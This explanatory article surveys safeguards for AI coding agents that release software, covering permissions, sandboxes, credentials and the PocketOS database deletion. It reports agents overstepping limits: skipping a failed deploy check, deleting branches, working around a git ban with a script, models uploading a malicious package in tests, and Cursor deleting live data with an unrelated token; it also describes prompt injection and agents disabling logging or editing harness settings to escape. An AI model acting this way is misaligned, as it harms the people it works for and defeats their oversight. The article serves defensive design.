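# Safeguards for AI agents that deploy and publish software

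## How AI agents come to release software, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Programmers use agents mostly to write and repair code. Agents can also deploy software (put it into operation on a server where people use it) and publish it (make it available for others to install or visit). Until recently, a person started both steps, even where automation did the rest. Now an agent can start them, sometimes after a human has given only an initial permission. Safeguards include limits on what an agent can access, approval of individual actions, checks on finished code, screening by the sites that host it, and contracts and laws that determine who is responsible for the damage when a release goes wrong.

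AI agents have become common tools for programmers in little more than a year. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional programmers use them at work weekly and 68% daily, based on a survey of more than 15,000 programmers between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells such tools, though it weighted the answers to correct for people who already knew its products. Figures from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are lower. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April poll used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which covers the site's larger annual survey of more than 30,000 people, reports that 66% of those who used AI used coding agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that people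 choose whether to answer the annual survey and that most hear of it through Stack Overflow's own channels.

Far fewer people use AI to release software than to write it. Stack Overflow found that only 20% used it for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems, against 67% for generating code in areas they knew. Yet Vercel, which hosts web applications, announced in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. Both figures can be right because Stack Overflow counted people while Vercel counted deployments, and one programmer whose agent redeploys after every edit can add dozens in an afternoon. Vercel also markets itself to customers who use agents. On GitHub, the largest public store of code, Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public proposals to change code.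 The true share is probably higher because this count misses agents that leave no such sign.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or edit a file. After a tool call, the program carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

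Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools, rather than following a fixed script as older automation does. A conventional deployment script stops when it fails, but an agent receives the error message as input and tries something else. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this behavior, as does much of the trouble it can cause.

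The model only produces text that names a command, and a surrounding program runs it. That program can also refuse the command or hold it until a person agrees. Engineers call this layer the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Most safeguards that act while an agent is working are in the harness or just outside it.

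The loop has a built-in weakness because tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's request. A web page or bug report that the agent opens becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system instructions ranked above the user's messages. These labels influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow the ranking.

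### From changed code to live software

A program's code is kept in a repository, a store that also holds its past versions. Anyone who wants to change the code works on a branch, a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. Automated tests run on the proposed change, and colleagues may review it. After the merge, a build step turns the code into a form that computers can install or run. The result then goes to a package registry or a host. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a public store from which programmers install software components. A host runs the servers behind a website or an online service. Many organisations automate the tests, the build and the delivery in a release pipeline, so a merge alone can release new code to the public. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents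 Create Accounts, Buy Domains* describes a protocol through which agents can now also open the hosting account and buy the web address.

Suppose that a small company runs a web service and also maintains an npm package, on which other packages in the registry depend. A customer reports a bug. One of the company's programmers gives an agent a single instruction: fix the bug, publish the fix as version 2.4.1 of the package, and redeploy the web service. The agent would take roughly these actions:

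1. Read the bug report and the source files it concerns.
2. Run the existing tests to reproduce the bug.
3. Edit the code and write a new test.
4. Download a newer version of an outside component that the fix needs.
5. Run all the tests again.
6. Push the change to a branch of the company's repository and open a pull request.
7. Merge the pull request into the main version.
8. Raise the version number to 2.4.1 and build the package.
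9. Upload the package to npm with the company's publishing credential.
10. Redeploy the web service with the host's credential, and read the logs to see whether it runs.

The programmer's one-sentence request didn't mention credentials, outside components or merging, so the agent decides how to handle them. Its edits to the code are easy to inspect and reverse because the repository still has the old files. The download, however, brings code written by strangers onto the programmer's machine. The push then makes the change available to colleagues, and the upload makes it available to anyone who uses npm.

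A colleague who carefully reviewed the pull request would miss much of this and would not see which passwords the agent opened while working on the fix. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the resulting code.

### Who controls what

Five parties have some hold on the agent in this example.

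| Party | In the example | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | How the model tends to behave, what it refuses, which customers keep access |
| Agent product maker | The company that built the coding tool | The harness: which tools the agent has, its default permissions, when it must stop and ask |
| Platform | The code host, npm and the web host | Who may upload, what proof of identity they need, what to scan and what to take down |
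| Deployer | The small company | Which credentials the agent gets, which systems it can reach, the rules for merging and releasing |
| User | The programmer | The wording of the task, the approval of actions, the decision to stop the agent |

None of these parties sees the whole process. The model developer has no independent way to know whether a given database holds test data or customer records. When npm receives an upload with a valid credential, it cannot tell from the credential whether the programmer meant to publish. The product maker's control is also incomplete. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which enforces limits on what commands can reach, applies only to the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic says more generally that a well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness, an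 overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

One organisation often fills more than one of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and makes Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. A freelance programmer is both deployer and user. This case is becoming more common. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 10.5% of respondents worked alone, up from 3.9% a year earlier. Programmers who work alone cannot follow a rule that a second person must approve each release.

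Governments have begun to make similar but coarser distinctions. Singapore's official guidance on agents now gives platform providers different responsibilities from system providers and app developers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Five causes of dangerous actions

An agent can take the same harmful step for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains a feature in which a second model approves or blocks an agent's actions, lists four.

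An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help with the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Actions like this are hard to catch because they aren't hostile and look like ordinary problem-solving.

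An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges an action's blast radius, which is everything the action could damage if it went wrong. In the running example, the agent might find a database's address in a settings file, assume the database is a test copy and clear it before running the tests, when the company's customers are actually using it.

In prompt injection, someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The customer's bug report could contain an instruction for any agent reading it to send the company's passwords to an outside address.

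Anthropic uses "misaligned" to describe a model that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might switch off the web service's logging during the redeployment so that nobody could trace what it did next. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. It has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, including one that involved uploading a malicious package to a public registry. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, but the models were recklessly pursuing the task their testers had set, which is closer to an overeager action than to a private goal.

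The fifth cause is a user who intends to cause harm. Someone might ask an agent to publish a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular one, to collect passwords from people who mistype. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats user misuse as a separate category, which also includes careless users who tell the agent to bypass a check because they find it annoying.

If the harness asks the user to confirm every upload, an attentive user can catch an honest mistake, but confirmation doesn't help when the user wants the damage. Other parties then have to stop the release. Anthropic argues that blocking the dangerous action works against all of the first four causes. It nonetheless tuned its own blocking system to overeager actions and honest mistakes, because those are the causes it has real examples of. It says overeager agents deleted remote branches after misreading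 an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

Anthropic observes that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to rule out. Its engineers divide the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing because companies keep giving agents more access.

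### Why a release is harder to undo than an edit

When an agent damages a file on the programmer's machine, the company loses some time, but a release reaches people who never agreed to let an agent work for them. Many projects that use an npm package automatically accept later minor releases unless someone has fixed the exact version, so version 2.4.1 can enter their next build without anyone there choosing it. Any fault in it can then reach those projects' customers.

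npm deliberately makes it hard to withdraw a package. Registry data is immutable, according to npm's unpublish policy, and a version number can never be reused, so the company could not publish a corrected file as 2.4.1. The owner of a newly created package can withdraw it within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. The company's package has dependents, so it can't be withdrawn under either rule. The company can publish a repaired version 2.4.2 and attach a warning to 2.4.1, but people can still install 2.4.1. npm regards this as a fair compromise, since removing a package would break the builds of everyone who relies on it.

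Even a successful withdrawal only prevents new downloads. Copies stay on the machines that have already fetched the package. If the build had accidentally included a file of passwords in version 2.4.1, the company would have to assume that strangers had them and replace every password.

A faulty release is easier to undo on the web service, because a host can usually put the previous version back within minutes. But by then the faulty version may have emailed customers or charged their cards, and restoring the old code doesn't reverse the emails or charges.

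## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

People who set up an agent usually sort its actions into three groups. The harness runs allowed actions immediately, holds "ask" actions until a person approves them, and refuses forbidden actions. Product makers ship default settings, which deployers and users can change. Very strict settings make people approve dozens of harmless steps, so they stop reading what they approve.

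Whether an agent may take an action alone depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much damage it could do, whether outsiders can see it, and whether the user authorised that specific action.

### Whether anyone can undo it

Many actions are harder to undo than a file edit, which the repository can reverse, but easier to undo than an npm upload, which is close to permanent. *CASEL* (2026), a method for choosing how an agent carries out each step, sorts actions into four classes: read, reversible, compensable and irreversible. A compensable action can't be undone, but a later action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge. CASEL offers human approval only for compensable and irreversible actions.

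*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades opening a pull request as reversible and deploying to production as irreversible. Since a host can restore the old version, grading deployment as irreversible makes sense only if the grade covers what the new version did while live. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) supports this reading. It recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than the command used, because reverting a local file doesn't retract a release.

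Suppose the agent, while testing its fix, marks 400 accounts in the live database as expired, and the web service emails those customers to say their accounts are closed. If the company has a snapshot of the database, it can restore every row, but some customers have already left. Because the action can't be fully reversed, it belongs under "ask". *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking automatic snapshots before an agent overwrites files or writes to a database. It also recommends human approval for irreversible external actions, because a snapshot can't undo an email, a published message or a call to another company's service.

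Even a local action can be hard to undo without preparation. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery on files, code repositories, a database and three browsers. Recovery depended on what state the system had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery route they used. Reviewers can also disagree about where a tool belongs on their five-level scale. They rated 536 tools, but only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched their own.

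### How far the damage reaches and who sees it

The same command can clear a test database or a live one, so its name is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. CASEL estimates the consequences of an action from a fixed severity for each tool, based on factors such as its privileges and the sensitivity of the data, and a factor for the size of the particular action, such as the number of records. A deployer can do the same informally by classifying each action together with its target.

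Pushing code shows why visibility needs a separate check. Pushing the fix to a branch of the company's private repository is routine, since colleagues see it and anyone on the team can delete the branch. But if the repository is public and the new test contains a customer's details from the bug report, the same command leaks those details, and deleting the branch doesn't remove the copies that strangers have made.

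Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in the Claude Code documentation, describes rules that the automated reviewer, the second model in auto mode, uses to consider content and destination together. By default, the agent may push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, but the reviewer blocks a push that would put secrets or personal data in a repository it has identified as public. If it can't determine whether the repository is public, it doesn't block the push for that reason alone, though other rules may still block it. A deployer who wants stricter control can put all pushes under "ask".

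Even when the repository is private, the same rules require the user to name both the source and the destination before an agent may commit material from sources such as SSH keys, browser profiles or conversation logs.

### Whether the user authorised this very action

An action can be small, private and reversible and still be unwanted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It separately scores how far the agent exceeded the mandate and how much harm the extra actions could do. Separate scores help in deciding which actions an agent may take alone, because harmless and dangerous excesses call for different responses.

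Users often leave the limits of a task unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same tidy-up request, and three of them destroyed an old settings file without the user's consent. The prompt omitted the authorised scope to test the agents' judgement, since an agent given the scope could check its actions against the text instead of inferring the limits. Deployers have good reason to write the scope down so that agents can make this check.

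In the running example, the programmer authorised the agent to upload version 2.4.1. This doesn't permit the agent to upload 2.5.0, or to switch off a failing test so that 2.4.1 can be published.

### Sorting the running example

A deployer can turn the tests into a sorting in four steps:

1. List the actions that the task needs, each with its target ("push to a branch of the private repository", not "push").
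2. Forbid actions that the agent never needs and that could do lasting damage.
3. Allow actions that are local, easy to undo and clearly within the request.
4. Put everything else under "ask", including any action missing from the list.

The ten actions from the running example then fall as follows, with two more that the agent might try.

| Action | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the bug report and source files | Allow, but forbid files that hold passwords | Reading changes nothing but can expose secrets |
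| 2. Run the existing tests | Allow, with a test database only | The agent can repeat a local test run without harm |
| 3. Edit the code and write a test | Allow | The repository keeps the old files |
| 4. Download a newer outside component | Ask | Strangers wrote it, and the request didn't mention it |
| 5. Run all the tests again | Allow once a person has approved the component | The tests now run the strangers' code |
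| 6. Push a branch and open a pull request | Allow if the repository is private, ask if it is public | Colleagues can close a pull request, but outsiders can copy it |
| 7. Merge the pull request | Ask | The merge may start the release pipeline |
| 8. Raise the version number and build | Allow | The result stays on the machine |
| 9. Upload the package to npm | Ask | The company can't withdraw it, and other projects may install it at once |
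| 10. Redeploy the web service and read the logs | Ask before redeploying, allow reading the logs | The host can restore the old version but can't recall emails or charges |
| Clear a database named in a settings file | Forbid | The fix doesn't require it, and customers may be using the database |
| Skip a failed check to finish the release | Forbid | The user asked for a fix, not a way around the check |

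Asking for confirmation before the upload is debatable, because the programmer has already explicitly requested it. But they made that request before the package existed, and asking again lets them see which files it contains. The delay does little harm compared with an upload that the company can't take back. A company that releases many times a day might reasonably skip the second question and rely on checks in its release pipeline.

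Claude Code's auto mode has similar defaults. It allows pull requests that match the user's request, and it blocks production deployments and merges that no human has approved. It is less strict about outside components, which the agent may install if the project's files already declare them.

### Written instructions

The simplest way to record the sorting is to describe it to the model. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reproduces the full instructions for OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The passage on action safety begins: "Carefully consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions." It lets the agent edit files and run tests freely. The agent must ask before three kinds of action:

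- destructive ones, such as deleting branches or dropping database tables
- ones that are hard to reverse, such as overwriting shared history or changing the release pipeline
- ones that others can see, such as pushing code, commenting on a pull request or sending a message

Under the passage, a user who approves an action once has not approved it in every context. When the agent meets an obstacle, it should look for the cause rather than bypass a safety check. It should also investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. If the user asks for more autonomy, the agent may proceed without confirmation but should still attend to the risks.

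Publishing a package isn't named in the passage, but a capable model can still work out that it is hard to reverse and visible to others. This is the main advantage of instructions over a fixed list.

Instructions, however, only influence what the model writes, so they can't enforce a limit. If the model still writes a command to publish, the harness runs it unless a separate mechanism stops it. Anthropic likewise says that written guidance for Claude Code affects what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program permits.

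Agents also follow instructions less reliably during long tasks. Bui reports that they routinely violate instructions after 30 or more tool calls, when the instructions are far back in the prompt, behind the tool output. This is an engineer's experience with one product, and Bui gives no violation rate. OpenDev inserts short reminders just before the relevant decision and limits how often each one appears, because the model stops responding to a reminder that appears every turn.

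A limit that the user states in conversation can be lost. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer treats "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block deployment. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction and, with it, the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

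### Command rules and permission tiers

A command rule is a line in a settings file that the harness checks before it runs a command. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a Codex rule consists of the opening words of a command and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. These rules govern commands that run outside the Codex sandbox. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. A rule can also include a reason, which Codex may show when it refuses a command, and sample commands that should or shouldn't match. Codex checks these samples when it loads the file.

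Agents often chain several commands together, so a harmless command could hide a destructive one later in the chain. Codex splits simple chains and checks each command separately. It treats a script that uses features such as variables or wildcards as a single command, so a rule that allows one part of the script doesn't allow the rest.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, a company that wants its agent to upload only to an internal registry can't deny all uploads and then allow uploads to that registry.

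Denying an entire tool goes further, because Claude Code then hides the tool from the model. Bui prefers this approach, arguing that a model that can see a dangerous tool can generate arguments for an exception or search for gaps in the rules. The approach works well for an agent that only reviews code but is harder to apply to one that releases software, since the same command tool may both run the tests and upload the package.

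Permission tiers set defaults for groups of actions. OpenDev has three: Manual requires approval for every tool call, Semi-Auto allows reads but requires approval for writes, and Auto approves everything except a short list of catastrophic commands, which it always blocks. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes approvals that last for different lengths of time. File reads need no approval, approval for file edits expires with the session, and a user can approve a shell command permanently for a project. Permanent approval needs care with releases, because "don't ask again" for an upload command would cover every later version.

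### Where people who work in software draw the line

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people sort actions in daily work. They interviewed 18 agent users between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others in the field to see whether the patterns held more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
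|---|---|
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of the machine) | 56.1% |
| Would never grant permission to delete | 23.4% |
| More willing if access is read-only | 98.1% |
| More willing in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing if the scope is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
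| More willing if they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |

People also relax as they get used to permission requests, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about them over time. The true share may be higher, since they were judging their own carefulness.

Far fewer people ruled out deletion than ruled out access to sensitive data, although 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion than to grant other permissions. This is probably partly because deletion is easier to undo than disclosure. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, but a password can't be made secret again once a stranger has seen it. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, which is harder to justify because agents obtain sensitive data by reading it.

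The interviews also show why permission and authorisation need separate tests. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. Another person refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach, such as between refusing to let an agent open a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password.

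The percentages are only a rough guide because the researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, and respondents chose from set answers. Interviewees also named production and cloud environments as limits, but the study gives no survey figure for these, so its findings are more useful for understanding access to a programmer's machine than releases.

### The problem of incomplete lists

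A common objection to sorting actions is that no list of them is ever complete, and Claude Code's history supports this. Version 2.1.195 added default blocks on changing DNS records, which direct a web address to a server, and on merging pull requests without human approval. Later versions added blocks on disabling security tests and on requesting credentials from a cloud host. Command rules can also miss actions they are meant to cover, because they match wording. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push" misses those with an option between "git" and "push", and that such a rule is not a security boundary.

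If the harness runs unlisted actions by default, every omission from the list is a security gap, but if it asks the user or refuses, an omission only delays the work. Claude Code has a mode for unattended pipelines that refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. Even then, an allowed command can do more than its name suggests. For example, permission to run the tests covers whatever the tests do, and the agent may have just rewritten them.

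Defenders of sorting reply that rules should judge a command by its effects rather than its wording. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard based on their reversibility classes on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In all 29 runs where they could attribute a successful attack to a particular action, the guard held that action for approval. A simpler rule that separated reads from writes did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. This is good evidence that effects are a better basis for rules than a read/write split, though 29 is a small number and Waghmare and Sufi were testing their own system.

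However, a harness can judge an action by its effect only if it can determine that effect in advance. Auto mode blocks a forced deletion if the command refers to its target only through a variable that the reviewer can't resolve, and the agent has to write out the path before it can continue. Labels supplied with tools are an uncertain guide to their effects. For 118 of 481 tools, the existing labels implied a different class from Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings.

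Users also struggle to write rules about effects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In the initial sample of 94, those who first wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 19 points less than those with an automated reviewer. The policy group had only 16 people, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Salerno and colleagues note that participants in this experiment set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act. The policy group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

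Effect-based rules therefore look more promising when a product maker or deployer supplies them as tested defaults than when each user writes them from scratch. If an upload must never happen, withholding the publishing credential from the agent is more reliable than any rule about commands or effects.

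## Limiting what the agent can reach: sandboxes, networks, credentials and budgets

An agent can sometimes get around a ban on a command by achieving the same result another way. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, relay reports of agents that were banned from using the git command and did the same work through a Python script. A deployer can instead limit which files any command can open, which servers it can contact, which credentials it can use and how much money it can spend.

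### How a sandbox works

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to write to a disk or open a network connection. When a harness starts a command in an operating-system sandbox, it gives the kernel a set of limits, and the kernel checks every later request against them. The limits also cover any programs the command starts, so a script the agent has just written can reach no more than the command that launched it.

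NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI security testers, recommends setting limits at this level because a harness can inspect a tool call before running it but cannot monitor what happens after the command starts another program.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which filters requests to the kernel. By default, commands can write only to the project's folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Even inside the project, Codex makes the repository's history and its own settings folder read-only.

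The harness's settings need protection from edits by the agent because they can contain commands that the harness runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. An agent that could edit them could escape its limits. NVIDIA's testers would block such edits even when the user approves them, so that the settings can change only when a person edits the file directly.

Under the Codex defaults, the agent in the running example can edit the code, run local tests and build version 2.4.1 without interruption. Downloading the outside component, pushing the branch, uploading to npm and redeploying the web service all need the network, so Codex must request approval. The sandbox therefore separates the actions in roughly the same way as a careful sorting would, without anyone having to list the commands.

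Sandboxes leave several gaps. Many restrict writing more tightly than reading, so an agent may be able to open password files elsewhere on the machine. NVIDIA's guidance recommends limiting reads outside the project folder but doesn't require it, although it notes that even the project folder often contains secrets. Many products, such as Codex, also run tools other than the command tool outside the sandbox, including MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol).

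Another weak point is the kernel, which Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers share with the machine they run on. Malicious code that exploits a kernel flaw can therefore take over the whole machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel instead of sharing the host's. NVIDIA's testers say that the running time a virtual machine adds is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. They also advise destroying sandboxes after each task or on a fixed schedule, because credentials and code from earlier work build up in long-lived ones.

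### OpenAI's own configuration

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) includes extracts from the settings the company's own staff use. Some are in an ordinary configuration file, and others are in a requirements file that administrators control and users can't override.

| Area | OpenAI's setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Requirements permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes | Staff can't select the mode that removes the sandbox |
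| Files | Codex may write to a general development folder | The agent can change any project kept there |
| Web search | Requirements permit only cached results | The agent reads from OpenAI's index instead of live pages |
| Network | Requirements allow OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login address, and block the text-sharing site Pastebin | Unfamiliar domains need approval |
| Login | The operating system's keyring stores Codex's credentials, and staff must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace | Company controls and logs cover the agent's use |
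| Commands | Rules allow viewing pull requests and inspecting servers | These commands run outside the sandbox without approval |

Users can't remove the limits in the requirements file, even when they're in a hurry. OpenAI distributes the requirements through its cloud service, Apple's system for managing company computers, and files on individual machines. It can test different versions on different teams, and the same settings apply to the desktop app, the command-line program and the code editor extension. An automated reviewer handles many of the requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so a person doesn't have to answer each one.

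Some of the choices favour convenience. Letting Codex write to a whole development folder saves staff from adding projects one by one, but a mistaken clean-up in one project can then damage others in the folder. The rule for inspecting servers covers read-only commands, but these can return stored passwords if the user's credential permits it, so OpenAI relies on someone having limited that credential separately.

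OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network rules block a request or prompt for approval, but the post gives no figures. The post is good evidence of what a company with expert staff considers workable, but weaker evidence of how much damage the settings prevent.

### Why allowing a domain is a coarse limit

A network policy is usually a list of permitted domains. In Codex, turning on network access without the filtering feature gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. With filtering on, commands can reach only the outside domains that someone has added to the list, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. OpenAI warns against a rule that allows every domain.

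Releases are hard to control with domain rules because one domain often serves both harmless and risky requests. npm accepts downloads and uploads at the same address. If the company in the running example allows that address so its agent can fetch an outside component, the agent can also use it to try to publish a package. Similarly, a program can read or create a public repository on the same code host. In each case, allowing the domain allows both kinds of request, so the agent's credential determines which it can make.

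Withholding the company's credentials doesn't completely close this route. An attacker who plants instructions for the agent can include a credential for the attacker's own account on a permitted domain. The agent could then send the company's code to that account, and the network filter would let it through as ordinary traffic to an approved host.

GitHub made typical compromises in the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent, which works on code on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall always allows the addresses that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. By default, it also allows package registries for twelve programming languages, common container image registries, and sources of operating-system components. Without these, the agent couldn't install what most projects need.

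An administrator can allow a domain or a longer web address. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. A rule for a longer address covers only one host, one protocol and the folders below a given path, so a company can let the agent reach one project on an internal registry while blocking another. Such a rule limits where a request goes but doesn't distinguish downloads from uploads.

GitHub states the firewall's limits plainly:

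- It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool.
- It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent begins.
- It works only inside GitHub's own environment for running automated jobs.
- A sophisticated attack may get past it.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which alerts reviewers to unexpected behaviour. However, by default an organisation lets each repository turn the firewall off, and repository administrators can add permitted addresses unless the organisation forbids it.

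### Narrowing a credential

A credential that permits only one task limits the damage an agent can do, whatever command it runs. Suppose the company wants its agent to redeploy the web service on the cloud host Railway. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can apply to a single environment, such as the test copy of a service. The company should choose the project token. An account token would also work, but it would give the agent power over everything else the company keeps on Railway.

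People often choose tokens with broad permissions because they are easier to get. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, now addresses this with ready-made sets of permissions such as read-only, write and CI/CD, each with a summary of what the token can do (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Guides can link to the token form with the right set already selected.

Read-only tokens are attractive for agents, but they can still expose secrets. Upstash, which sells messaging and data services to programmers, offers a read-only token for sharing with AI agents and warns that it still gives access to logs and messages. Users can hide sensitive fields separately.

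The company must also decide how long the credential lasts. If an agent leaks a token that never expires, it may still work when someone finds it years later, whereas a thief has little time to use one that expires within the hour. NVIDIA's testers recommend a credential broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on request.

An agent that works under a programmer's account has all of that person's rights. Giving it a separate account lets the company grant it fewer rights and revoke its access without locking the programmer out. *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (Snowflake, 2026) describes a related method for Snowflake's data service, in which an administrator sets a limit that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent gets only the rights that both the user's role and the limit allow, so it can never have more rights than the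 user. If the programmer may read and delete tables but the limit permits only reading, the agent can only read.

The company should keep credentials where the agent can't read them. Vyskočil and colleagues note that an agent needs a key to contact the service that runs its model, but a hijacked agent could send that key to an attacker. They conclude that the key has to stay outside the agent's container. A program outside the container can then add the key to each outgoing request. OpenAI uses a simpler method for Codex in the cloud. A setup phase can use secrets to install components, and the system deletes the secrets before the agent starts.

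Hiding a credential from an agent prevents theft but not misuse. If an outside program attaches a powerful key to any request the agent sends, the agent can still trigger a deletion without seeing the key. A company that hides its credentials also has to limit what they allow.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

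According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held live customer data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

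On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. Both sides said this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). That figure excludes most of the outage. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

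Railway's reply, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central events but differs on two important points.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway offered no way to narrow tokens and gave no warning of this one's power | Narrower tokens existed, but the creation page didn't make the right choice obvious |
| The deletion | One request deleted the volume with no confirmation | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
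| The backups | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite |

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the token's purpose, the unrelated file and the harm to rental firms. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though Railway presumably learned this from Crane.

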